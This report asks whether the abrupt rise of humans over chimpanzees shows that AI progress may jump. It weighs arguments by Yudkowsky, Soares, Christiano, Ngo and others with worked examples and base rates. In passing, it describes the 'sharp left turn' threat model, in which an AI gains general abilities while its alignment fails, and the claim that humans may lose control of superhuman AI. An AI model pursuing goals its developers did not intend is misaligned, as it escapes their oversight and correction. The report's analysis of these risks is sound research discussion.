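# Can the speed of human evolution tell us whether AI progress will jump?

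## The question and the terms it needs

Life on Earth is about four billion years old. Farming, writing and industry all began in the last twelve thousand years. Some researchers think this contrast is a clue to how artificial intelligence (AI) may develop, while others think it is no clue at all.

The dates themselves pose little difficulty. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024) uses genes that had already duplicated by the time of the ancestor of all living cells to date that ancestor to about 4.2 billion years ago. *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution* (Westall, 2025) describes tenuous signs of life in rocks from 3.8 to 3.7 billion years ago and abundant signs only from 3.5 billion. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the split between the human and chimpanzee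 lines to only 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. Fossils suggest a slightly earlier split, since *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* (Longman and Shaw, 2025) dates the oldest known member of the human line to between 6 and 7 million years ago. Most of the later dates below also come from that paper.

| Event | Years ago | Share of the time since the common ancestor |
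|---|---|---|
| Common ancestor of all living cells | 4.2 billion | 100% |
| Human and chimpanzee lines part | about 6 million | 0.14% |
| Earliest evidence of *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 | 0.007% |
| People begin to domesticate plants and animals | 12,000 to 10,000 | 0.0003% |
| Writing appears in southern Iraq | a little over 5,000 | 0.0001% |
| Industrial Revolution begins in Britain | about 250 | 0.000006% |

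Natural selection ran for billions of years before any animal could learn to farm or to build an engine. Once one could, it transformed much of the planet in a few thousand years. Some people infer that AI might make a similar jump, because training an AI system also consists of many small changes and might also produce something that learns by itself and gains more than training could have added directly. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejects this inference but describes it as its supporters would in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He writes that evolution built a "much faster human inner optimization process", and that training may do the same. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, accepts the inference. He argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that humans are the one real example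 of intelligence being developed, and that they sharply changed the trends in such things as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity.

This report asks whether human evolution tells us anything about neural networks, and if so, by what kind of inference. The human case might count as one example in an estimate of how often great changes come suddenly, or it might reveal a mechanism that AI development shares. One example is weak evidence of how often something happens, even if it is a dramatic one. It can be enough to learn from a mechanism if we understand it well, but the lesson applies to AI only if AI development has the features that the mechanism depends on.

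### Selection, gradient descent, and what they build

In this report, an optimisation process is any process that repeatedly changes something so that it scores higher on some measure, whether or not anyone intends the result. Human evolution and AI development both fit this definition.

Natural selection is change in a population's inherited traits because some variants leave more offspring than others. *Not impressed by the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis* (2022) quotes the school example of eyesight. An animal with poor sight has young that, through a random mutation, see slightly better. They live a little longer, breed a little more and pass the improvement on. Some of their descendants see better still, and after a few hundred million years this process has produced the eyesight of owls. Each step is tiny. If carriers of a new variant leave 101 surviving young for every 100 that the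 others leave, the variant needs about 700 generations to spread from one animal in a thousand to one in two.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way to train a neural network, which is a formula with a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. A computer takes a random sample of data, such as passages of text, has the network predict each next word, and measures the error. It then calculates how the error would change if each parameter went up a little, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. If the error rises by 2 for each unit of increase in some parameter, and the step size is 0.01, that parameter goes from 0.50 to 0.48. The computer then repeats the process with another sample. The "gradient" is the list of these rates of change for all the parameters, and "stochastic" refers to the random sampling. Natural selection has no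 equivalent of this list, since mutations arise whether or not they would help.

Some optimisation processes shape a system that itself learns. Selection acts on the genome, an organism's inherited DNA, and the genome guides the growth of a brain, which then learns from experience. Here selection is the outer process and the brain's learning is the inner process. Selection works one generation at a time, while a brain changes from moment to moment. Soares points out that humanity reached the Moon without first spending many generations selecting for better rocket engineers. The engineers learned their trade with brains that selection had shaped for other work. Much of what they learned came from other people through cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to the knowledge and skill it receives and passes them on, until they exceed what one person could discover.

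SGD is the usual candidate for the outer process in AI. A trained language model can pick up a pattern from a few examples in a user's prompt without any change to its parameters, which is a modest example of an inner process. People disagree about whether SGD corresponds to natural selection or to the learning of a single brain.

### Four things that people call a jump

The debate mixes together four claims that can be true or false independently. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology to learn about AI, has the most exact definition of a sudden jump in level. It calls such a jump a discontinuity, meaning an advance far above what past progress on the same measure would predict. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) expresses the size of the jump in years. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention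 takes it to 800. That is 100 years' worth of progress in 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. A discontinuity of 10 to 100 years counts as moderate, and one of 100 or more as large.

After such a jump, the measure may go back to rising by 2 a year. In an acceleration, the rate itself goes up and stays up. Land speed records accelerated without a large jump. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years when it compared the records with a single straight trend through all of them, but around the arrival of jet-propelled cars the pace of improvement went from 1.8 miles per hour a year to 164. The airspeed record both jumped and accelerated. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, put the record 19 years ahead of its trend, and from then on the record grew by 129 miles per hour a year instead of 16.

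Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people disagree about how long it would last and how smooth it would be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions AI Impacts reports, calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test, in which a takeoff is slow if the world's output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years. AI Impacts applied the same four-to-one pattern to the past and found that world output had departed from it only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, in the age of early farming and the first cities.

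A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous. Tom Davidson, who models AI's economic effects, expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expects significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski.

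Soares uses "sharp left turn" to mean something more specific, a sudden gain in the generality of an AI's abilities, at which point earlier methods of alignment stop working. Alignment here means making the AI pursue what its developers intend. His model is again human evolution. Hunger and the sex drive once led apes to leave descendants, but when people became able to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. Soares adds that he does not mean an AI that rewrites itself, since humans outstrip the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. Multicore's short definition in *Sharp Left Turn*, on the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, keeps the split between ability and alignment but omits the suddenness, so two people can use the phrase for different forecasts. Someone who doubts the sharp left turn can still think a fast takeoff is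 possible. Pope, for example, thinks one could happen if AI systems took over much of the work of AI research.

### How the choice of measure makes a jump appear

Brain size and control of the environment are both reasonable measures of human evolution, but one can rise smoothly while the other jumps. In an invented example, the brains of a line of apes grow by 100 cubic centimetres every 200,000 years, or 10,000 generations. Each generation discovers ten useful skills and also learns a share of the skills its elders had. That share rises evenly with brain size, from half at 500 cubic centimetres to all at 1,000. When the young learn half, the group's stock settles at 20 skills, because each generation loses ten and discovers ten. In general, the stock settles at 10 ÷ (1 − share), but once the share reaches 100%, the stock grows by ten skills every generation without settling.

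| Brain size (cubic centimetres) | Share of skills the young learn | Skills after 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 20 |
| 600 | 60% | 25 |
| 700 | 70% | 33 |
| 800 | 80% | 50 |
| 900 | 90% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100% | about 100,000 |

Here the number of skills stands for control of the environment. Brain size stays on its trend throughout, but skills go up by 50 in one step and by almost 100,000 in the next, a gain that would have taken some 400 million years at the preceding pace. Whether this looks like a discontinuity depends on how often skills are counted. An observer with one excavated camp from each 200,000 years would report a discontinuity, while one who counted skills in every generation would see an acceleration without a leap, from almost no gain per generation to a steady gain of ten. *Continuity Assumptions* illustrates this with a drawing of a cliff, in which a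 continuous but very steep curve looks like a step from far away or in low resolution.

This can happen without any threshold in the underlying process. In Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a machine's IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, the result is a paper in a third-tier journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, the machine transforms society, though its IQ has again only tripled. Economic measures can mislead in a similar way. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI accounts for very little until it is nearly powerful enough to transform everything. Steady technical progress then produces an abrupt change in output, which fails Christiano's test.

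Whether real technologies count as jumps also depends on the measure. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons advanced the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but it found no clear advance in energy per dollar, though the evidence for that was weak. The result also depends on the trend one assumes for the chosen measure. The tonnage of the British navy's largest warships shows eleven moderate discontinuities between 1637 and 1876 if one assumes linear or exponential growth, but none if one fits a hyperbola, a curve whose percentage growth rate keeps rising.

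### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something has happened across a set of past cases, used as a starting estimate for a new one. That set is called the reference class. Suppose a builder promises to fit a couple's new kitchen in six weeks. Of the last ten kitchens fitted in their street, seven took longer than ten weeks. Those ten kitchens are the reference class, and seven in ten is the base rate. But this builder fitted only two of the ten, and finished both on time. The couple's house is also older than its neighbours, and nobody has inspected its wiring. Kitchens in the street, kitchens by this builder and kitchens in old houses are all defensible reference classes, and they lead to different forecasts.

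To study sudden progress in technology, AI Impacts gathered 38 historical trends and found that 32% contained at least one large discontinuity that clearly broke with the past. The group had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats the figure as something like an upper limit. Averaged over the length of the records, there was about one such jump per trend per thousand years. AI Impacts describes an "extremely low base rate for all technologies" in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, where AGI means AI with human-level general ability. It finds no convincing argument that a large jump in AI is more likely than that base rate suggests, though it regards the question as open.

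That estimate classes AI with other technologies. AI could equally be classed with economic transitions such as the Industrial Revolution, which were gradual, or with evolutionary steps such as the one from ape to human, which looks abrupt. Alexander describes how easily this becomes "reference class tennis", in which each side answers one comparison with another. He extends the exchange to comparing AI to a turtle, because it has a hard case, and to a tiger, because it is dangerous.

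The rise of humans is a reference class with only one member, so a forecast based on it depends largely on AI progress having similar causes. Pope calls it a "very bad reference class" and argues that if the cause of the human jump is known, and AI development lacks that cause, forecasters should stop citing evolution altogether. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this rule would exclude nearly all historical comparisons, because it rejects every past case whose mechanism is understood and does not directly apply to AI.

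## The case that the human jump is evidence about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the argument from human evolution to the economist Robin Hanson in a public debate in 2008. Hanson thought AI would change the world over decades or centuries, through many inventions by many people, as farming and industry had. Yudkowsky thought the change would take between a few hours and a few years, according to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

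Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is an imaginary conversation between two observers who have watched the universe up to the first humans but have never seen intelligence at work. The sceptic argues that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without making anything as intricate as a dividing cell, so brains might at best work 50% faster than natural selection. The believer thinks that brains with language, building on each other's work, might be a thousand times faster. Even the believer is too cautious, since the boldest prediction in the dialogue is that a billion years from now brains will need only ten years to design a machine with a thousand parts.

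The sceptic also asks why chimpanzees would fall behind, since they share 95% of their genome with early humans and should therefore be 95% as good at trading ideas. The believer can only guess at reasons. What young humans learn might compound, or slightly better abstract thought might let a mind find good designs much sooner. Thinking might also have a threshold, so that a mind missing one part can do far less than a mind that has it. In the comments on the post, Yudkowsky wrote that he mainly wanted to counter absurdity bias, the habit of rejecting a prediction because it sounds ridiculous. He added that the arrival of AI would not be like the arrival of humans.

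### What each improvement cost

Yudkowsky made a more exact argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asks how much work it takes to improve a mind, and whether each improvement takes more work than the last. The answer matters most for an AI that improves itself by doing AI research. Suppose such an AI needs 100 days to double its ability, and that with twice the ability it works twice as fast. If every doubling takes the same amount of work, the second takes 50 days and the third 25, and in principle any number of doublings would take less than 200 days in total. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, a doubling comes every 100 days. If each takes ten times as much work as the last, the second takes 500 days and the third 2,500.

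Yudkowsky looks to human evolution for evidence of how the difficulty of further progress changes. By his rough dates, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, a small-brained early member of the human line, to *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. If progress had become ten times harder, a second step of the same size would have taken 32 million years. But the second step may have been a much smaller improvement, and nobody has a scale for comparing the two. Yudkowsky therefore looks for other signs that progress was getting harder.

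The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allows it to do the same work with 19%. If more thinking would bring little benefit, selection should favour a smaller brain that saves the energy. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concludes that better-designed brains made extra brain tissue more worth having, though he says that this gives only the direction of the effect and not its size. The growth also seems to have stopped, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today.

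He also points to humans' lack of rivals in intelligence. If each gain had been much harder to evolve than the last, other species should have caught up while our ancestors were evolving the next one. Chimpanzees, for instance, should have acquired a simple language during the long time it took humans to evolve grammar. Yet humans are far ahead of every other species in intelligence, whereas none of the millions of poisonous species has far better poison than all the others.

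The mathematics of selection also limits how much the advantage from each improvement to the brain could have shrunk. A mutation that raises the number of surviving offspring by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a whole population of *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time is 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.3%, the chance is 0.6% and the time is about 8,750 generations. If improvements to the brain had brought smaller and smaller advantages, brain evolution would have almost stopped. But this limit applies to offspring and only indirectly to intelligence. If our ancestors all competed for the cleverest mate, a tiny gain in intelligence could have brought many more offspring. Yudkowsky accepts that his argument is weaker to the extent that this happened.

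Yudkowsky thinks selection on brains almost certainly grew stronger, because early humans competed with their wits more than other animals do. This alone could explain why progress seems to have sped up, and he does not claim that improvements became easier for evolution to find. His 2013 argument requires only that they did not become much harder to find, so it does not need a jump in human evolution. He forecasts a sudden rise because an AI could improve itself, which the inventors of farming, science and computers could not do.

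### Many abilities at once

Yudkowsky has also argued that the human case shows a jump, and that the jump came from generality. In a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about why chimpanzees achieve so little. Natural selection favoured human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, but those brains also made possible the Moon landing and nuclear power plants. Building a nuclear power plant takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy, which none of our ancestors practised. Yudkowsky infers that a few genetic changes to an ape can open up many fields at once. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but less than 10% of the human impact on the world.

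He sees something similar in AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. It added little to earlier AI techniques but played far above the trend for Go programs. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander illustrates the point with neuron counts. The step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and the step from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to spaceships. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. If AI follows the same pattern, most increases in size will bring ordinary progress and one will bring far more.

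Soares's sharp left turn depends on the same kind of generality. He expects AI systems to start working well in fields far from their training, including those that would let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees do not. He expects this because the same general skills are useful everywhere. Someone who can plan several steps ahead and work out why a plan failed can use those skills on a canoe or a rocket. In a follow-up post, Soares describes general ability as a well that a system slides into, and adds that alignment does not spread to new fields as readily.

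Yudkowsky and Soares returned to human evolution in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its central claim, according to AI Frontiers' summary (2025), is that humans will lose control of superhuman AI unless they refrain from building it. The first chapter, "Humanity's Special Power", discusses what intelligence is and whether it has a practical ceiling, according to the online supplement *Resources for Chapter 1*. On the podcast *Clearer Thinking*, the host asked Soares why people should not take comfort from how helpful ChatGPT and Claude seem, and Soares answered with the book's analogy to human evolution. Used this way, the analogy is about what an AI would end up wanting, and someone could accept it and still expect AI's abilities to grow smoothly.

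### The argument step by step

The version of the argument that relies on a jump in human evolution has five premises about biology, AI or the similarity between them, and two conclusions. This count treats the shared history of humans and chimpanzees as one premise.

| Step | Claim | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans control their surroundings far more than chimpanzees do, although the two lines parted recently and few genetic changes separate them. | Biology |
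| 2 | Greater intelligence explains most of this difference in control. | Biology |
| 3 | Selection had favoured intelligence all along, as a means of leaving descendants. | Biology |
| 4 | So many small changes under steady selection produced a sudden gain in intelligence. | Biology (follows from 1, 2 and 3) |
| 5 | Developers also improve AI through many small changes, and favour intelligence all along. | AI |
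| 6 | Intelligence responds to such changes in AI much as it did in our ancestors. | The likeness between them |
| 7 | So AI is likely to make a sudden gain in intelligence. | AI (follows from 4, 5 and 6) |

Step 2 is open to doubt, as Yudkowsky himself points out, because humans are also far more numerous than chimpanzees and can talk. The more of the difference we credit to numbers and language, the less we can credit to better individual brains. And if our ancestors already crossed a threshold when they became able to accumulate knowledge, AI cannot gain by crossing it again. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only just past the threshold. They cannot copy a skill straight from one brain to another or make a thousand Einsteins, and AI systems might be able to do both. He admits that going from no shared knowledge to a little might matter more than going from a little to perfect sharing.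 But the gains that followed the printing press seem to have been larger than those that followed speech and writing, which came long before it. He thinks records of past growth can hardly settle the question.

Christiano rejects step 3 because he thinks selection mostly favoured things other than the abilities that make humans powerful. Step 3 also fits badly with Yudkowsky's own view that selection on brains grew stronger. If the pressure changed, step 4 no longer follows, since a sudden change in what selection favoured could have caused the sudden gain. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky granted that AI's progress towards generality should look at least somewhat different from evolution's, because developers are aiming for generality.

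Step 6 applies the argument about apes to machines, and Pope rejects it because he thinks the human jump had a cause that AI development lacks. Yudkowsky defends a similar step by comparing engineers with natural selection. He argues that engineers can hold a whole design in mind and correct it before they build anything, so they should be able to do whatever selection did, and more easily. He would be astonished if they took 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to reach the level of *Homo sapiens*, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years over the first stage and less than two million over the second.

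He grants that the 90 years are possible, but thinks them improbable without a specific reason to expect the last stage to be so hard for engineers. The most likely reason, he says, is that a machine might match *Homo erectus* at most tasks without working like it, much as chess programs beat people without being able to do anything else. AI had already moved some way in that direction by 2021, when Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as better than a chimpanzee at a wide range of writing tasks but less deeply general. An AI that gains its abilities in a different order from animals may reach a threshold at a different point than our ancestors did, or never reach one.

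### Possible, likely, or measurable

The human case might show that a jump can happen, that one is fairly likely in AI, or even how large and fast it would be. One example is enough to show that a jump can happen. Anyone who believes that small design changes always bring small changes in power has to explain how small changes to apes led to nuclear weapons. This removes a general objection to a jump in AI, but it doesn't show that one is likely or how large and fast it would be. A commenter on *Surprised by Brains* called the dialogue a brilliant parable about possibility that has no bearing on probability.

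The argument shows that a jump in AI is fairly likely only if step 6 holds and the human jump was not a fluke. The evidence on whether it was a fluke is biased, because there is nobody to notice on planets where intelligence never evolved. Yudkowsky answers with an example in which many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, and each lock takes ten hours or more on average. The few who succeed will have spent about an hour on each lock, whether its average was ten hours or a hundred. Similarly, if evolution had to get through several very unlikely steps, they should be spread roughly evenly over the history of life. The few million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo sapiens* are too short to plausibly be one of these steps. So getting from apes to humans was probably about as easy as it looks, and any great stroke of luck came earlier. This makes the human jump better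 evidence about apes, but it doesn't show whether AI resembles apes in the relevant way.

Estimating the size or speed of an AI jump from the human case requires much stronger assumptions. Alexander attempts it, though he calls the comparison forced. If the history of animal intelligence began 500 million years ago and that of AI in the mid-1950s, the seven million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees correspond to about one year of AI research. Counting instead from the common ancestor of all life, 4.2 billion years ago, gives six weeks, and counting from our mouse-like ancestors of about fifty million years ago gives ten years. The argument gives no reason to prefer one starting point over the others, or to expect research and evolution to progress at proportional rates at all.

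The size of the human lead over chimpanzees is also hard to apply to AI. Our ancestors gained that lead partly because genes for better brains could not pass from one species to the other, whereas a company can often copy a rival's ideas. Yudkowsky says that his own model makes only vague, qualitative predictions, and he criticises Hanson for using past eras of economic growth to predict how fast the economy will double in the next one.

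## The reply that evolution was not aiming at human abilities

Christiano thinks the comparison between humans and chimpanzees is the best argument for a sudden rise in AI, but still a weak one. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he starts from the general expectation that somebody usually builds a slightly worse version of a machine first, because it is easier to build. If a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would change the world almost as much, the world will have changed a great deal before the very powerful one arrives. In *arguments about fast takeoff*, he writes that this pattern has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The gap between chimpanzees and humans looks like another exception.

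Christiano attributes this to what natural selection favoured. A chimpanzee leaves more young if it is better at finding food or dealing with rivals, but it gains little from being slightly better at technology, science or passing on culture. These abilities overlap a little with the ones a chimpanzee needs, which is why selection eventually produced humans. But selection had hardly acted on them, so there may have been simple changes that would have greatly improved them without benefiting a chimpanzee.

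The traits that selection favours can also change quickly. When an animal or its surroundings change, a skill that once had no effect on how many young the animal has may begin to make a large difference. Selection then starts to act on that skill, which may improve far faster than before.

AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start. A company with an AI at the chimpanzee's level would work as hard as it could to make it useful, and the resulting system would be nothing like a chimpanzee. Christiano thinks that such a system would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive lead over everyone else if it had existed in 2018. He finds it conceivable that a mind no cleverer than a crow would beat humans at science if it were designed for science. He therefore expects the usefulness of AI to rise more smoothly than human power did, though not slowly by ordinary standards.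 He does not extend this forecast to features that nobody is working to improve, and he thinks rapid changes in such features happen all the time in human technology.

### Two traits and one target

An invented species of ape shows how this could happen. Each ape has a score for strength and a score for copying, its skill at learning from others. For the first five periods of a thousand generations each, only strength affects how many young survive, so fitness equals the strength score. Then the apes come to depend on nuts that are hard to open, and copying begins to matter too. Fitness is now 0.6 × strength + 0.8 × copying. Selection acts more strongly on traits that matter more, so in each period it raises a trait's score by ten times the trait's weight in the fitness formula.

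| Period | Strength | Copying | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 7 | 62 | 41 | 70 |
| 9 | 74 | 57 | 90 |

Strength rises by 10 a period at first and by 6 after the change. Copying stays at 25 for five periods and then rises by 8 a period. Fitness rises by 10 a period throughout, since 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 10 after the change. Someone who recorded only copying would see a sharp break even though fitness grew steadily. A breeder who gave copying a weight of 0.8 from the beginning would have seen it rise by 8 every period, with no break. Christiano expects AI developers to be in this breeder's position.

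The break in this example is an acceleration. For copying to leap within a single period, it would have to be unusually easy to improve, as Christiano's "simple changes" would make it. Suppose copying responds five times as readily as strength. It then rises by 40 in the first period after the change, and fitness rises by 35.6 instead of 10. So a shift in the target can hide an acceleration from someone who tracks fitness, but a large leap should also show up in fitness, unless the individuals who make the leap gain little from it.

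### Fitness was the target all along

One objection is that selection always favoured fitness, and humans have now taken over the world, so the jump seems to have come on the measure that selection was improving. Christiano anticipated this and gave two answers. First, selection cannot look ahead, so a skill's benefit to an animal's distant descendants does not make selection favour it today. Second, selection acts on individuals, while human intelligence mainly benefits groups. An early human who taught a neighbour's child to make an axe helped the group but gained almost nothing. On this account, humans took over the planet almost by fluke, as a side effect of the smaller advantages that selection was acting on.

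Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defends this reply with an example about studying. A physics student reaches general relativity, needs abstract algebra to understand it, and learns the algebra quickly thanks to years of physics. The student's ability in algebra jumps while their ability in physics climbs steadily. It would be odd to call the late start in algebra an oversight, because the student was trying to learn physics. Shah suggests a similar test for culture, which is whether a monkey born with a slightly better capacity for culture has more young. If it does not, selection was not favouring culture, however much the monkey's remote descendants might have gained from it. Finding out when selection began to favour culture in our own lineage requires evidence from fossils and tools.

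Christiano adds a point about probability. The human jump could have happened because intelligence, unlike other technologies, naturally improves in jumps, or because selection and engineers differ in what they aim at. He finds the second explanation simpler, and the more plausible it is, the less the human case can teach us. Suppose that, even if intelligence naturally improves smoothly, there was a one-in-two chance that a changing target would produce a jump like ours. The chance of such a jump if intelligence naturally improves in jumps was at most one, so seeing the human jump can at most double the odds that intelligence improves that way. If the chance of a jump from a changing target was only one in ten, the human case could multiply those odds by up to ten. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that theories devised to excuse an awkward fact often were not very probable to begin with. Neither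 of them has a way to measure how likely a changing target was to produce the human jump.

### Simple changes in apes and in AI

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, examined the argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He gives roughly a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. He counts a change in animals as simple if perhaps 100,000 years of moderate selection for early culture could have produced it, a small fraction of the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

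Chimpanzees have good memories and social skills, but they have nothing like human language or teaching. Ngo gives a 45% probability to the explanation that best fits Christiano's argument, which is that selection did not directly favour culture in such animals. The ability to use language is useless without a listener, and the listener needs some assurance that the speaker is not lying. But Ngo has doubts even about this explanation, because many animals evolved altruistic behaviour despite similar obstacles, perhaps starting among close relatives. If early culture would have been even more useful than altruism, it is puzzling that it did not evolve in the same way.

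He thinks there is a 40% chance that advanced culture was of little use until animals had better general and social skills. As with the apes who learned skills from their elders, small improvements in copying can then bring larger and larger benefits, whatever selection favours. Raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90% to 95% doubles the average number of individuals it passes through before someone gets it wrong. One commenter objected that easy skills would spread long before hard ones, so the number of skills might still rise gradually. Ngo agreed this was a good point, but thinks copying accuracy probably matters more when one skill builds on another.

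Ngo gives the remaining 15% to the idea that culture was too complex to evolve until other abilities were in place. Human infants learn language very easily, and this may depend on earlier selection for general thinking. If so, an AI might also gain some important skills quickly once it had others. Ngo therefore puts a little over half his weight on explanations that allow a sharp rise in AI abilities even if developers aim at the right thing throughout.

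Ngo and Shah also disagree about a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys, always selecting those that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expects the monkeys to get there much more smoothly than humans did, while Ngo leans slightly towards a rise about as abrupt as ours. Nobody can run this experiment, but it separates the two views well because the goal of selection is fixed, leaving only the question of how abilities respond to that selection.

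Ngo bases the low figure for developers on the history of science. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their book *Perceptrons*, and researchers in other fields have made equally large oversights. Ngo suspects that a scientist who had never seen culture would not have predicted its enormous benefits for chimpanzees.

A late discovery might also have a larger effect in AI than elsewhere, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. Suppose an insight doubles what each unit of computation achieves. It adds the equivalent of 10 units if researchers find it when they have 10, and 1,000 if they find it when they have 1,000. An insight that only saves a fixed 10 units matters less as computing power grows. Ngo's best guess is that AI research used to depend more on insights that replaced computation and now depends more on those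 that multiply it.

One commenter multiplied Ngo's two figures and got a 15% chance that Christiano's argument is right, if it needs a yes to both questions. The commenter concluded that Ngo should have become much more confident of a fast takeoff than he had. Ngo replied that he was rebutting a rebuttal of one argument for a claim, and that this many steps into a debate, both sides are ignoring most of what matters. Multiplying the figures also assumes that the two questions are independent, but Ngo thinks they are closely related.

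Shah thinks Ngo should ask what standard developers use to judge their results, not how good they are at finding improvements. Even if developers were as poor at optimising as natural selection, Shah would expect continuous progress as long as they kept judging AI systems by how useful they are. Greater skill might even bring larger jumps, as a deeper understanding of physics did with nuclear weapons. Ngo replied that developers might spend long periods looking in the wrong direction. Shah would find this more convincing if Ngo could show that developers do not select for intelligence or culture.

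Shah is right that skill and target are different, but a constant target does not guarantee a smooth path. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, an early reply to Christiano, pictures all possible designs as points on a landscape. Natural selection and gradient descent both move across it in small steps, roughly in the direction of greatest local improvement. A process that follows steep slopes in intelligence is more likely to find a cliff than one that follows slopes in something else. If a cliff lay on our ancestors' path, developers who aim at intelligence may reach one sooner. A commenter defended Christiano with a different reading of the same history, in which there need not have been a cliff because selection began to favour intelligence very late and progress from then on was continuous, though fast by evolutionary standards.

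### Yudkowsky's answers and the search for a bet

In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky denied that smooth progress in AI follows from the difference between what selection favoured and what developers want. In his view, Christiano assumes smoothness by default, finds a difference between evolution and AI development, and then returns to the default, ignoring the human case. Yudkowsky wanted an account of how effort turns into ability that fits the human case and still implies smooth AI progress. Selection came across a design as general as the human brain, whatever it was favouring, and engineers might too.

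He also argued that a constant target can lead developers away from general intelligence. For example, an investor might own the cheetahs, want the fastest animals on Earth, and be able to copy whatever works in other species. The investor would improve the cheetahs' muscles and tendons, or try to copy falcons, and would ignore humans. A thousand years ago, humans still had no way to outpace a cheetah. General intelligence eventually produced machines faster than any animal, but only after a great deal of it had accumulated.

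Christiano thought the comparison left out the most important use of intelligence. Humans are good at breeding animals, so an investor in cheetahs could have used human help long before anyone could build a car. In the same way, AI could help engineers design better robots well before it could replace them. This is a good answer if early AI is general enough to help with such work, which is part of what the two men disagree about.

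They had trouble finding events on which their predictions differed. Christiano expected AI to become gradually more valuable in many industries and investment in it to eventually reach trillions of dollars. He thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in one year before any catastrophe. If some system could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, he expected that another system, years earlier, could have done so in a month. He guessed that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually.

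Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised if Codex had stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. He expected regulation to hold back the economic effects of AI, so world output might stay on trend until the world ended. He also thought the decisive system could be an odd prototype at the edge of a large field, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane was. Christiano objected that someone who rules out so little in advance should not take credit when something surprising happens.

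A surprising result came up that November. EfficientZero, a program that plays Atari video games, learned them from about two hours of play, by one estimate a quarter of the experience an earlier program had needed. Yudkowsky thought that this, if true, contradicted Christiano's view. Christiano replied that few people had worked on the problem, and guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of two and four times. He accepted that his forecast depends on transformative AI coming from a crowded field, with more work behind it than language models had in 2021. Yudkowsky thought it might come from a field as neglected as this one.

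Christiano and Yudkowsky did agree on one bet, about whether an AI could win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance below 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as above 16%. Yudkowsky won the bet. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a Google DeepMind system solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42.

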